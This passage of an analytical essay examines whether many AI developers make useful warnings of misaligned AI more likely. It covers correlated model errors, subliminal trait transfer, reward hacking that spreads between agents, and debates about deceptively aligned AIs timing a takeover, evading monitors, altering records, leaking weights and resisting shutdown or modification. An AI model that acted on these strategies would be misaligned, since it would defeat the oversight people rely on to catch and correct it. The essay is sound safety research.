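Developers differ in judgement as well as in ability. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why this matters even if they all want what is best for everyone. In its model, each of *N* agents can take an action that affects all the others. Each estimates the action's value, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Whether anyone acts therefore depends on the highest estimate, though the average may be quite accurate. If the action is harmful, and each agent has a chance *p* of wrongly thinking it good, the chance that somebody goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. When the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, *p* is 16%, and the chance that somebody acts is about 50% with four agents and 97% with 20.

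If the action is to put an unsafe AI system into use, the developer that most overestimates the system's safety will probably go first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the curse to AI in this way, and the number of developers could be large. It cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those programmes were probably near the frontier, though, and an overconfident developer with a weak system might cause a small failure that serves as a warning.

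The curse is more dangerous if the least cautious developer is also among the most capable. A careless developer that is always a few months behind produces warnings, but it may cause the disaster itself if it leads. *To regulate or not* (2019), which also models an AI race, finds that a larger group of teams is more likely to include one that always ignores safety, and that this team then wins. Carlsmith also considers the possibility that a careless developer leads, since money and effort spent on safety can slow a developer down. But he points out that socially responsible developers often have more resources and talent.

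The same reasoning applies to publishing a model's weights. If ten developers have equivalent models and nine decide that publication is too dangerous, the tenth can still make the capability available to everyone. One company's judgement could then raise the number of developers who could cause a large failure from ten to thousands.

Agents who know about the curse can protect against it by being more cautious. In one version of the model, two agents do best if each acts only when its estimate is above 0.54, and four agents do best with a threshold of 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* likewise rejects the idea that the curse affects all agents as such. But choosing the right threshold requires a rough idea of how many others face the same decision. That number is hard to know when a capability is spreading quickly and some developers keep their work secret.

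The unilateralist's curse can also help warnings get out. Bostrom and colleagues observe that the more journalists have access to a piece of information, the more likely one of them is to publish it. Similarly, a fault known to a hundred developers is harder to keep quiet than one known to two. A norm against acting alone would make such disclosures less likely, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support a general norm of this kind. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* quotes this concession against them.

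### What nobody has measured

None of these models can give a real probability, because nobody has measured *c*. People can try to count small failures, but large ones are too rare. If 20 developers went five years without a large failure, *c* might be close to zero or as high as 0.03, since even at 0.03 there would be a 5% chance of seeing no large failures in that time. With a two-year response, the chance of a usable warning from 20 developers is 96% if *c* is 0.001 and 28% if it is 0.03. Those five years would also mostly involve weaker systems than the ones people are worried about.

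Expert judgement doesn't narrow the range much. In April 2021, Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and 13 months later he raised it to more than 10%. Spread evenly over the period, 5% is a rate of about 0.001 per year for all developers together. Gan uses a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe in 18 months, which implies a rate of about 0.92 per year, nearly 900 times as high. The two figures cover different periods, and Gan's applies only to the takeoff.

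The effect of adding developers depends heavily on which of these rates is closer to the truth. At the lower rate, people would have a 99.8% chance of getting two years to act after a warning, and having fifty times as many developers would reduce that chance only to 90%. At the higher rate, the chance would be 16%, and doubling the number of developers would reduce it to about 2%.

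## Do systems from different developers fail in the same ways?

Extra developers make it more likely that a weak system fails first, but only if their systems fail independently. In the model with a capability scale from 0 to 1, the lowest failure among nine independent developers comes at an average level of 0.1. If there is instead an 80% chance that all nine systems share a fault and fail at the same level, which averages 0.5, the average for the lowest failure rises to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42. A single developer would average 0.5, so the other eight lower it only slightly. They also only slightly reduce the risk of a disaster without warning. If any failure above 0.8 is a catastrophe, the chance that the first failure is catastrophic is 20% with a single developer and 16% with these nine, compared with about one in two million if the nine were independent.

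The 80% is made up, but engineers have overestimated independence before. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, in the hope that they won't all make the same mistake. But people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same hard places. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts that when Knight and Leveson tested the idea, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independent programs would.

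When many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, researchers call it monoculture, after planting a single crop that one disease can destroy. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that monoculture can do harm even without such a shock. In the paper's model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm that its rival can also use. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. With an independent ranking, it might have found someone the algorithm had underrated. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly intuitive conditions, the algorithm can be accurate enough that each firm would choose it whatever its rival did, even though both firms would do better on average if both used human evaluators.

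Later work disputes how much this matters, even in hiring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on the loss and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the markets it models. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that monoculture makes it more likely that every employer will reject the same people. Even if both objections are right, a second check from the same source still finds little that the first one missed, which is what matters for warnings.

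### How often do models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models. On one leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

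Models from the same company agreed more often, but on the first leaderboard accuracy made a much bigger difference. Being from the same company raised the rate of agreement by about 2 percentage points. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the rate was more than 13 points higher, regardless of who made them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance alone, so high agreement may mean very little. Their measure is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. It is 0 for independent models and can't exceed 1. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those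 from other developers in its group. More capable models made more similar mistakes. This is worrying because the most capable systems could also cause the largest failures.

But some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and the 33% baseline doesn't account for this. Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for it in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* by using other models' answers to estimate how attractive each wrong answer was. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks, asking each model every question five times. They also measured how similarly each pair of models writes by checking how well a compression program could shorten the two models' texts together. On a scale where 0 means no more shared errors than chance would produce and 1 is the maximum, the pairs that wrote most alike scored 0.17 and those that wrote least alike scored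 0.09. So the choice of models affects how many errors they share, but even the least similar pairs shared more than chance would explain.

Models also share errors on tasks without fixed options. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical for human forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because an event that surprises every forecaster pushes all their errors in the same direction. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different small models making rough numerical estimates. If errors have a correlation of *r*, averaging *N* estimates is as good as averaging *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) independent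 ones. At 0.59, thirty estimates are worth about 1.65 independent ones, and adding more models could not raise this above 1.7.

Shared errors also make failures harder to catch, because companies increasingly use one AI model to check another's work. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after accounting for accuracy. A company that buys its monitoring system from a competitor may therefore get a less independent check than it expects.

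All of this concerns errors of knowledge and judgement. An agent that falsifies stock records and locks out the accountant has a different kind of fault. Two models can give the same wrong answer to a chemistry question without sharing a tendency to deceive people.

### Do followers inherit faults from leaders?

Followers might pick up such tendencies if they train on a leader's answers. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 may have learned from the outputs of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Nobody has confirmed this, and Z.ai didn't respond to Axios' request for comment.

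In 2025, Cloud and colleagues published evidence that traits can pass between models through an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats the experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers, then train a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats much more often than it did before training, although cats never appeared in its training data.

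If a misaligned goal could spread this way, filtering the data wouldn't stop it. But the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the settings of LoRA, a training method that adds a small set of adjustable parameters to a model and leaves the original ones fixed. It disappeared when they trained the whole model, and it usually weakened or disappeared when the instructions at the start of the conversation differed from those in training.

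The transfer of traits through training data is even weaker between different developers' models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two student models on the same million number sequences, which came from a version of Alibaba's Qwen that favored cats. The student built on the same Qwen model named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while the one built on Meta's Llama did so in only a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that this happens because the training data carries the trait partly through internal features specific to one model, and other models respond to them differently.

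Ordinary text seems to pass on traits more easily than numbers do. In *Imprinting* (2026), a student model whose teacher was willing to accept harm to people also accepted such a risk, while a student with a more careful teacher chose the safer option. Removing the bad examples may not prevent this transfer. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) describes students that inherited unsafe habits that never appeared openly in the training data, and *Imprinting* notes that researchers have also shown transfer between model families through cleaned-up records of an agent's work. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), misalignment transferred even when the student wrote all the text itself and the teacher only scored it.

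Inheritance can also help people find faults. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested students of models that researchers had trained to hide a behaviour. The students were significantly more likely than their teachers to reveal the behaviour when asked, so information about it seems to have transferred better than the tendency to hide it. The method mostly stopped working when the student had a different base model (the model before the later stages of training) from its teacher. A leading developer could use the method to look for hidden faults in its own systems, but a rival that imitates a closed model probably wouldn't expose much by accident.

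### Can cheating spread between working agents?

Systems can also become more alike after training, by working together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied agents that cheat on a task to pass an automated check. Vaid gave them programming problems with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions told them not to work around the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

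Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Its agents cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' work. Of those that saw a cheat the system had accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid then put one cheating agent into each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the code of six neighbours. Without warnings, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%. Warnings were much less effective after the system had accepted a cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated.

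The habit ended when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. An agent that received only a predecessor's notes was barely more likely to cheat if the predecessor had seen a cheat accepted. The cheating seems to have spread through what the agents could read, and their trained parameters never changed. A fault could spread this way between companies whose agents share code or records, but not to a company that works separately.

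All five OpenAI models and two small open-weight models, from Meta and Alibaba, cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. That result may not hold for Anthropic's other models. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### Do followers copy safeguards as well as capabilities?

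The clearest difference between developers is in their safeguards. GLM-5.2 was only about four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking, but much further behind in refusing to help with attacks. The safety organisation SaferAI gave it tasks in offensive hacking and in biology that could serve good or bad ends, and it refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. If GLM-5.2 did learn from Claude's answers, it didn't learn to refuse as Claude does. Developers trying to catch up have little reason to train on refusals, because refusals contain nothing that helps them do so.

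*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models to explain a flaw in each of 430 pieces of vulnerable software, demonstrate it, and build a working attack. Security experts rated how much each demonstration would help an attacker. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of safe ones. The three open-weight models rarely refused, and they succeeded at 59% to 64% of the risky requests whose results the researchers could check.

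CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 were more mixed. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used publicly known tricks for getting around refusals. But it never refused during ten long tasks that involved building attacks without an obviously malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards.

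Whether a developer is an American leader or a Chinese follower doesn't fully explain how safe its models are. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), direct attempts to make OpenAI's open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, do harm succeeded 70% of the time. The model was substantially less safe than every closed model in the comparison, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Followers can also be careful. Axios reported that Z.ai gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 before publishing its weights. Doing so controls who gets the model first, but not what people do with it after publication.

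Systems from different developers can have the same capability but fail at very different rates, at least when the failure involves a person misusing the system. Refusal tests are weak evidence about misalignment, because a model that helps any hacker who asks might be no more likely than Claude to pursue goals of its own.

### What do shared faults do to warnings?

A warning from one AI system is more useful when other systems share the same fault. Suppose nine drug suppliers use ordering agents from nine developers, and an accountant at one supplier catches its agent falsifying stock records. If the agents had nothing in common, the other eight suppliers would learn little about their own agents. If there is an 80% chance that all nine agents share the fault, the other suppliers should check their records that afternoon. The developers might also be able to use the same fix.

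The other suppliers benefit only if their agents haven't failed already. A shared fault doesn't necessarily make every agent fail at once, because agents in different warehouses meet the conditions that trigger it at different times. Warnings may be most useful in this case, since the first failure gives people a chance to prevent eight others.

A common trigger is much worse because it can make all nine agents fail together. An attacker might send them all the same malicious message, or a sudden shortage might lead them all to falsify their records in the same week. Suppose each agent has a 10% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, there is a 61% chance that at least one agent fails and almost no chance that all nine do. If a common trigger causes every failure, the chance of any failure is only 10%, but all nine agents fail at once. This mostly means fewer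 warnings from small failures and fewer disasters from large ones, but a large failure would leave hospitals with no working supplier. Misaligned systems might also act together deliberately, which would be worse than failing together by coincidence.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that when a few models support services in healthcare, finance and education, one fault can affect all those services. It adds that even separately developed models may share vulnerabilities, because they seem to process information in similar ways.

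How much a company can learn from someone else's accident depends on the fault. If a model makes a bad error of knowledge or judgement, competitors should assume that their own models might make the same error, especially if the models are highly capable. A hidden trait is most likely to be shared by models with the same base. A failure in one altered copy of an open-weight model should alarm everyone who runs another copy, but it is weaker evidence about a rival's model. If a criminal uses a follower's model because it lacks safeguards, the leading developers can truthfully say that their own models would have refused. These accidents may be the most common kind among followers and are the easiest for leaders to dismiss. None of these experiments measured whether developers working separately tend to produce models with the same misaligned goals, which would matter most for the largest failures.

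How fast diffusion affects the variety of failures depends on how followers get their models. Followers who download the same model get its faults along with its capabilities, so a hundred of them may fail in few more ways than one would. Followers who build their own models probably avoid some of the leader's faults. But slowing diffusion wouldn't necessarily add much variety, since Kim et al. and Goel et al. both found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, even when different companies build them.

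## Would a misaligned AI reveal itself sooner if it had rivals?

A misaligned system might avoid failing where people could see it, unlike the developers' systems in the simple models, which failed at random. Researchers call a system deceptively aligned if it has goals of its own but behaves well in training and testing because it expects its developers to change it or switch it off if it doesn't. Such a system would give no warning until it expected to be able to pursue its goals without being stopped.

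How long a misaligned AI waits before acting could depend on which other AIs exist. Fast diffusion makes a multipolar takeoff more likely, in which AI capabilities rise rapidly but several developers or systems advance together and none dominates. A rival with different goals might push a misaligned AI to act before it was ready, and a premature attempt would be an unusually clear warning. The AI would have no such reason to hurry if the rival shared its goals.

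### How copying could remove warnings

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that advanced AI systems will probably be very similar even if many organisations use them. He gave five reasons:

- Training an advanced system will cost far more than running it, so whoever trains one can afford to run many copies. Adapting those copies to new jobs will be cheaper than training a new system for each job.
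- Most other organisations will find it cheaper to buy, license or use a copy than to train a competitor.
- The few that insist on having their own system, such as a government that distrusts a foreign one, will follow the leader's method closely, because a failed training run would be so expensive.
- Developers will use their first advanced system to help build the next one, which will probably end up with similar goals, good or bad.
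- Costs will eventually fall far enough for reckless developers to match that first system. But the leaders will have moved on by then, and the reckless developers' systems will be too weak by comparison to threaten humanity.

If this is right, advanced systems will all be aligned or misaligned to about the same degree. Suppose the first one is deceptively aligned and its developers miss this in training. Its copies and near-copies will have similar goals and cooperate easily. None has to fear that another will seize control first, or that a successor with different goals will replace it. They can wait for the best moment and then act together, so that people cannot recover. Hubinger therefore expected that, by default, there would be no warning shot for deception, even if progress is slow and many organisations are involved.

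On this view, copying a model removes warnings, and fast diffusion makes copying easy. If a hundred companies run the same open-weight model, there may be a hundred chances of an ordinary accident. But if the model is deceptively aligned, all the copies will wait for the same moment to act.

Fast diffusion strengthens only some parts of the argument. An organisation that can download a good model has even less reason to train its own, but reckless developers are harmless only if they are far behind. When followers trail by four to eight months, a reckless developer's system may be nearly as capable as the leader's. Someone also objected in 2020 that a competitor might copy whatever makes a system useful and skimp on the work that makes it safe. Followers have done roughly this by skimping on training their models to refuse harmful requests. Aligned and misaligned systems could then exist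 at the same time, and the aligned ones might help people catch the misaligned ones.

### Does the argument need a sudden jump in ability?

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that it makes little sense to call systems similar without saying in what respect. He expected developers to use the same algorithms but adapt their systems with very different data, and he thought a system's alignment would depend a lot on that data. Hubinger thought that adapting a general system mostly changes which task it does, not its underlying goals.

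They also disagreed about where misaligned goals come from. Hubinger expected training to favour certain simple substitutes for the intended goal, so separate training runs would often produce the same ones. Others expected these goals to be more or less random. This matters for rivalry because ten developers could produce ten AIs that share a goal or ten that each aim to get rid of the others. Measurements of how similar models' mistakes are don't show whether their goals would be similar. Even a shared goal may not be enough for cooperation, since two identical systems can come into conflict if each seeks power for itself.

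Shah listed five ways in which people might get a warning about deception. He thought similarity would affect only one of them.

| How the warning arises | Effect of similarity, according to Shah | Effect of similarity, according to Hubinger |
|---|---|---|
| A system too incompetent to count as aligned or misaligned does something bad, and this makes clear that more capable versions would deceive people | None | Unsure, but he wouldn't call it a warning about deception |
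| A misaligned system tries a deceptive plan and people catch it | None | Less likely, because a joint attempt is harder to bungle |
| A misaligned system expects replacement and tries a plan that will probably fail | None | Less likely, because its successor will probably share its goals |
| A person convincingly demonstrates that a system is misaligned | None | None, but he wouldn't call it a warning shot, because the system does no harm |
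| Another AI convincingly demonstrates it | Less likely | Less likely |

Hubinger and Shah disagreed partly because only Shah counted faults that developers find in training as warning shots. Hubinger accepted that similarity between systems wouldn't really change the chance of finding a fault in the laboratory. Both therefore thought people could get warnings in a world of near-identical systems, if laboratory findings count.

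Shah's main objection was that the argument depends on a sudden jump in capability. The world's AIs would collectively have to go from barely being able to deceive anyone to being able to coordinate a successful takeover. If their ability grew gradually, there should be a period when their attempts at deception were clumsy enough for people to notice.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked on AI scenarios at the AI Futures Project, answered that no sudden jump in ability is necessary. Suppose AIs become able to deceive people in year one, to judge in year two whether a takeover would succeed, and to take over the world in year four. All three skills can improve smoothly, and there will still be no failed attempt, because by the time an AI tries, it will be right to expect success. Kokotajlo compared this to a mutiny. The captain may get no warning because the crew keep quiet until enough of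 them are ready, even though nobody has suddenly become more able.

This answer depends on the order in which AIs acquire the skills. If they learned to judge their chances only in year six, some would probably overrate themselves and fail before year four. The answer also works better for takeover attempts than for smaller crimes. Shah asked why an AI wouldn't trick a chief executive into handing over the company's money. Kokotajlo replied that the executive would try to get the money back and shut the AI down, so the theft would usually be a mistake. He allowed for exceptions, such as an AI that had a short-term goal or used the money to run a copy of itself in North Korea. Shah pointed out that people deceive each other constantly without first being able to take over the world. Kokotajlo agreed that AIs would behave like this if takeoff were slow and involved many different systems, but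 he thought such a takeoff unlikely.

Shah then estimated how likely different incidents were, assuming gradual progress and that nobody has solved the problem by the time AIs capable of causing them are doing a significant amount of work. He gave a 95% chance of incidents with minor damage, such as a cleaning robot that sweeps dust under the rug although it knows its owner would object. He gave 90% for something like embezzlement, 60% for a major event such as an AI secretly planning to blow up a building, and 20% for a failed takeover. The last figure excludes takeovers that other AIs prevent, because he thought people would already have lost meaningful control by then. A rival AI that stopped a takeover might therefore save people for the moment without giving them a warning they could use.

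By the end, Shah agreed that a successful takeover might come without a failed attempt before it, but he didn't think this mattered much. He expected smaller incidents to make people a lot more cautious. Kokotajlo expected only a moderate increase in caution.

### Would a rival force it to act early?

According to Hubinger, a deceptive AI might reveal itself too soon if it were unsure of success but feared losing its chance, because another deceptive AI might act first or a system with different values might replace it. *Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning* makes a similar argument about AIs at roughly 70% to 120% of human ability. Such an AI probably couldn't destroy humanity, but if its developers may discard it after testing, it has little time and may as well try. The essay concedes that there may be no period when AIs are in this range if development goes very quickly from far below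 human ability to far above it.

Replacement threatens a misaligned AI only if its successor has different goals. *Making deals with early schemers*, which discusses paying AIs with hidden goals to cooperate, gives two reasons to doubt that the successor would share the first AI's goals. If the first AI cares about itself in particular, it would gain nothing from a successor that cares about itself rather than about the first AI. And if the developers failed to align the first AI, it isn't clear why that AI would do better at aligning its successor. A comment on the paper suggests that developers could vary the training data and its order so that successive misaligned AIs would be less likely to share goals. This could make an AI more willing to accept a deal, but it could also make it more desperate.

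The blogger titotal has modelled an AI's choice between attacking now and waiting. Let *p* be the AI's chance of defeating humanity if it attacks now, and *n* the number of AIs that would then fight each other for control, each equally likely to win. The AI's overall chance of getting what it wants is *p*/*n*. Suppose *p* starts at 1% and doubles every year, while *n* starts at one and grows by half every year. The AI does best by waiting about 6.6 years, until *p* reaches 100%. Its overall chance is then nearly 7%, and people get no warning. If instead *p* grows by half every year and *n* doubles, its overall chance is highest on the first day, so it should attack at once, even though it will fail 99% of the time.

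In this model, rivals cause early attempts only if their number grows faster than the AI's own chance of success. Fast diffusion increases the number of rivals, *n*, but it may also increase the chance of success, *p*, since a world that uses AI in every warehouse and power station is easier for AIs to take over. The model counts only AIs with incompatible goals as rivals, because those are the ones that put each other under pressure. A hundred copies of one open-weight model that all want the same thing count as one AI and can wait. An AI that would settle for a small share of the world's resources might bargain with its rivals or with people instead of attacking.

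An AI under this pressure could also try to slow its rivals down. titotal suggests that it might arrange for a competitor to cause a disaster that kills a few hundred or a few thousand people, so that governments restrict new AI systems. The disaster would warn people, but they might learn the wrong lesson and trust the AI that arranged it.

### Do the most overconfident systems go first?

Even without pressure from rivals, some AIs could attack too early by mistake. In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, titotal simulates a thousand hidden AIs that each estimate how long they must prepare before attacking. Most guess roughly the right answer, ten years, with a standard deviation of two years, but the most overconfident one attacks first, typically after about 3.8 years. With ten AIs, the first attack typically comes after about 7.5 years, and with only three, there is a decent chance that it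 isn't premature.

titotal also tried a version in which developers release the AIs over five years. The preparation they need falls from ten years to one as they improve, and they get better at estimating it. Half of the first attacks came within about 1.7 years, and the typical first attacker was 7.6 years too early. The weak systems had a head start on the competent ones.

The result depends heavily on the AIs making different mistakes. If all thousand were copies that made the same estimate, there would be no overconfident minority. Partial similarity would also delay the first attack considerably. It would come after 3.5 years on average if the AIs' errors were independent, but after 6.9 years if the errors had a correlation of 0.77, as three companies' models had when forecasting real events. That is about the same average as for ten independent AIs. In about 4% of cases, no AI would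 attack too early.

Fast improvement can also remove the warning. In another version, titotal spread the releases over 50 years and let the preparation time an attack needed fall from 100 years to one. The early AIs were far too optimistic, but they were still preparing when later ones overtook them and attacked successfully. When the initial preparation time was 70 years instead of 100, the first attack was again premature. titotal accepts that the argument fails if an AI goes from harmless to unstoppable almost at once, though he considers such a jump very unlikely.

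The same idea appears in auctions as the winner's curse. If many people bid for an oil field of uncertain size, the winner is usually someone who overestimated it. Similarly, the first AI to attack has probably overrated its chances, and an AI with poor judgement may well be less capable in other ways.

Careful bidders correct for the winner's curse by bidding less than their own estimate, and a careful AI could similarly wait longer than its own estimate suggests. If all the AIs in titotal's first simulation added about 6.5 years, the first attack would come after ten years on average. But the right correction depends on how many other AIs there are, as it does with the unilateralist's curse, and waiting is risky if new rivals keep appearing. One careless system is also enough to produce a warning, unless the AIs are very alike.

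Developers can make the same correction by preventing early attempts. The better they are at this, the more capable an AI must be to get past them, and the more likely it is to succeed when it does. A developer that stops a weak AI's attempt still gets a warning if someone recognises what the AI was trying to do. If the safeguards discourage weak AIs from trying at all, there is no attempt for anyone to notice.

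*Preparing for a warning shot*, a 2026 post, argues that early failures look more likely now than they once did because AI abilities are so uneven. A model that is superb at some things and very weak at others could overestimate itself or misunderstand a constraint that ruins its plan. Developers also replace their models frequently, which gives a model less time to pursue a long plan and may encourage clumsy attempts. The post claims only that the chance of a prominent warning isn't trivial, not that one is likely.

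Uneven ability makes an AI more likely to reveal itself early only if it is weak in the right skills. An AI that is excellent at hacking but bad at judging its chances might well attack too soon. One that is excellent at deception and at judging its chances, but can't yet run a factory, would know it had to wait. Developers who train their models separately are more likely to produce at least one whose weaknesses could lead it to reveal itself early, because a copied model has the same strengths and weaknesses as the original.

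### Could rivals keep a misaligned AI quiet?

Rivals can also discourage an AI from misbehaving. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes a world where AIs run most factories, investment firms and police work, and mostly monitor each other. If one AI misbehaves, the others can stop it or report it, so a misaligned AI behaves well for as long as takeover is impossible. Once AIs could take over by acting together, each has a reason to join if it expects enough of the others to join too. Christiano compares this to a coup. Everyone may stay loyal because they expect others to, until a war or another shock changes their expectations.

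There might be few small attempts in such a world. Suppose six of ten misaligned AIs must act together to succeed. If each will join only after five others have, none will act. If one were reckless enough to act anyway, it would act alone and fail, which would be an excellent warning. But suppose the other nine differ, so that one would join after seeing one AI act, another after seeing two, and so on. Then the same reckless act would lead all ten to join. A greater variety of AIs makes it more likely that one will act first, but it doesn't guarantee that the first attempt will fail.

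Christiano expects plenty of strange behaviour along the way. An AI that only wanted to control its own computer for thirty seconds would do so as soon as it could, and that would be good evidence. But like Carlsmith, he worries that training systems against each small failure could teach them to avoid only what people will catch, though he doesn't know how likely this is. With many developers, people would discover small failures sooner, but more companies would also be training their systems against them.

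His earlier essay, *What failure looks like* (2019), describes how small failures could be common without preventing a large one. People use AI to pursue measurable goals, such as raising profits or reducing reported crime, and these goals slowly diverge from what people want. Some systems also seek influence and behave well to get it. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company takes its investors' money or a police system resists officials' attempts to shut it down.

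People broadly understand the danger in this scenario, but they can't agree on how large it is, and reducing it is expensive. They may wait for a clear warning that never comes. If they are good at stopping small failures, they may not get any medium-sized ones. Eventually, a war, natural disaster or cyberattack makes a few automated systems fail. This disrupts others, which fail in turn, until people can't regain control. For this to happen, the AIs need only depend on each other and respond badly to the same conditions, without having agreed on a plan. So a diverse set of AIs would be unsafe if they all relied on the same power grid or the same few suppliers.

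AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026) imagines both kinds of rivalry in a scenario where three American companies are about a month apart. One company's AI removes a safety check from hospital software to make it faster, and four patients die. Its records show that it knew about the risk and told nobody. In response, Congress requires companies to hand over their most capable models for testing. The accident is a warning about deception, and it comes from a weaker system than the one that later causes the crisis.

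The more capable AI, Agent-4, expects its developer to discover its aims and shut it down. It acts early but not clumsily, letting Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. The copy then joins forces with a misaligned Chinese AI instead of fighting it. In America, the government orders Agent-4 and a rival company's AI to test each other. The rival correctly concludes that Agent-4 is misaligned, but Agent-4 has altered its records and casts suspicion on its accuser, so the human experts can't be sure. The president shuts it down anyway. Agent-4 later leaks its weights, so any government with enough computing power can run it.

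This is a story whose writers chose a fast takeoff and an AI that wouldn't accept being shut down, so it isn't evidence that rivals would behave this way. But it does show that anyone hoping for premature attempts is assuming that an AI in a hurry will do something people can see. Stealing or leaking a copy of the AI is quick and may go unnoticed, and the AI is more likely to find organisations willing to host it if many are eager to catch up.

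### What the misbehaviour of 2025 and 2026 shows

AI models began to deceive people well before they could take over anything. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an early version of Claude Opus 4 that lied about its goals, hid its abilities, left itself secret notes and tried to write self-propagating malware. *If Anyone Builds It* adds that a variant of OpenAI's o1 tried to overwrite its intended successor, and that other models have tried to blackmail their operators to avoid being modified. A commenter on *Preparing for a warning shot* thought a 2026 security incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face also fit the post's description.

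These cases are evidence against the strong claim that AIs will hide every sign of misalignment until they can win. They fit Shah's expectation that small deceptions come first. They also make it plausible that the prospect of replacement leads to early, clumsy attempts, since some of the models acted when they faced replacement or modification. But the threat came from the models' own developers, in tests people had designed, and none of the cases shows a model acting sooner because a competitor was catching up.

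They are much weaker evidence about long-term plans. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from an American think tank, calls a system misaligned whenever its behaviour differs from what its developers or users intended, which includes advising someone to walk to a car wash. It also notes that experiments can't fully explain why the more worrying behaviour emerges. MIRI cites a user's report that a Claude model apologised for cheating on a programming task, then cheated again in places that were harder to spot. This looks like the kind of learning Christiano fears, but it is a single report, and the model may have been trying only to finish the task.

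The evidence is also unavoidably biased, because people can list only the deceptions they discovered, and a model that concealed its goals perfectly would not appear. We would expect clumsy deception from today's models whether later models will keep failing visibly or learn to wait, so seeing it should do little to change anyone's estimate of which will happen. *If Anyone Builds It* takes the pessimistic view that "superintelligences don't give warning shots", and that any clear disaster will come from a much weaker AI. Developers could then blame the disaster on that AI's stupidity and argue for building a smarter one.

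If models stop misbehaving in tests, it will be hard to tell whether they have become safer or better at hiding their misbehavior. Having several independent developers could make this easier. If one company's models suddenly stop cheating while equally capable models from other companies continue, outsiders can ask what changed in training and test whether the improvement holds in unfamiliar situations. They can learn much less from this comparison if all the companies have adapted the same open-weight model.

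## Are small failures noticed and recorded?

Most of the misbehaviour described so far happened in tests, where people were watching for it. Elsewhere, the only trace of a failure may be a few lines in a log that nobody reads. In 2026, leading developers searched their own logs and found failures they had missed for weeks or months. Public databases of AI incidents rely on published accounts, so they could not have recorded these failures any earlier.

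### How does an event get into a database?

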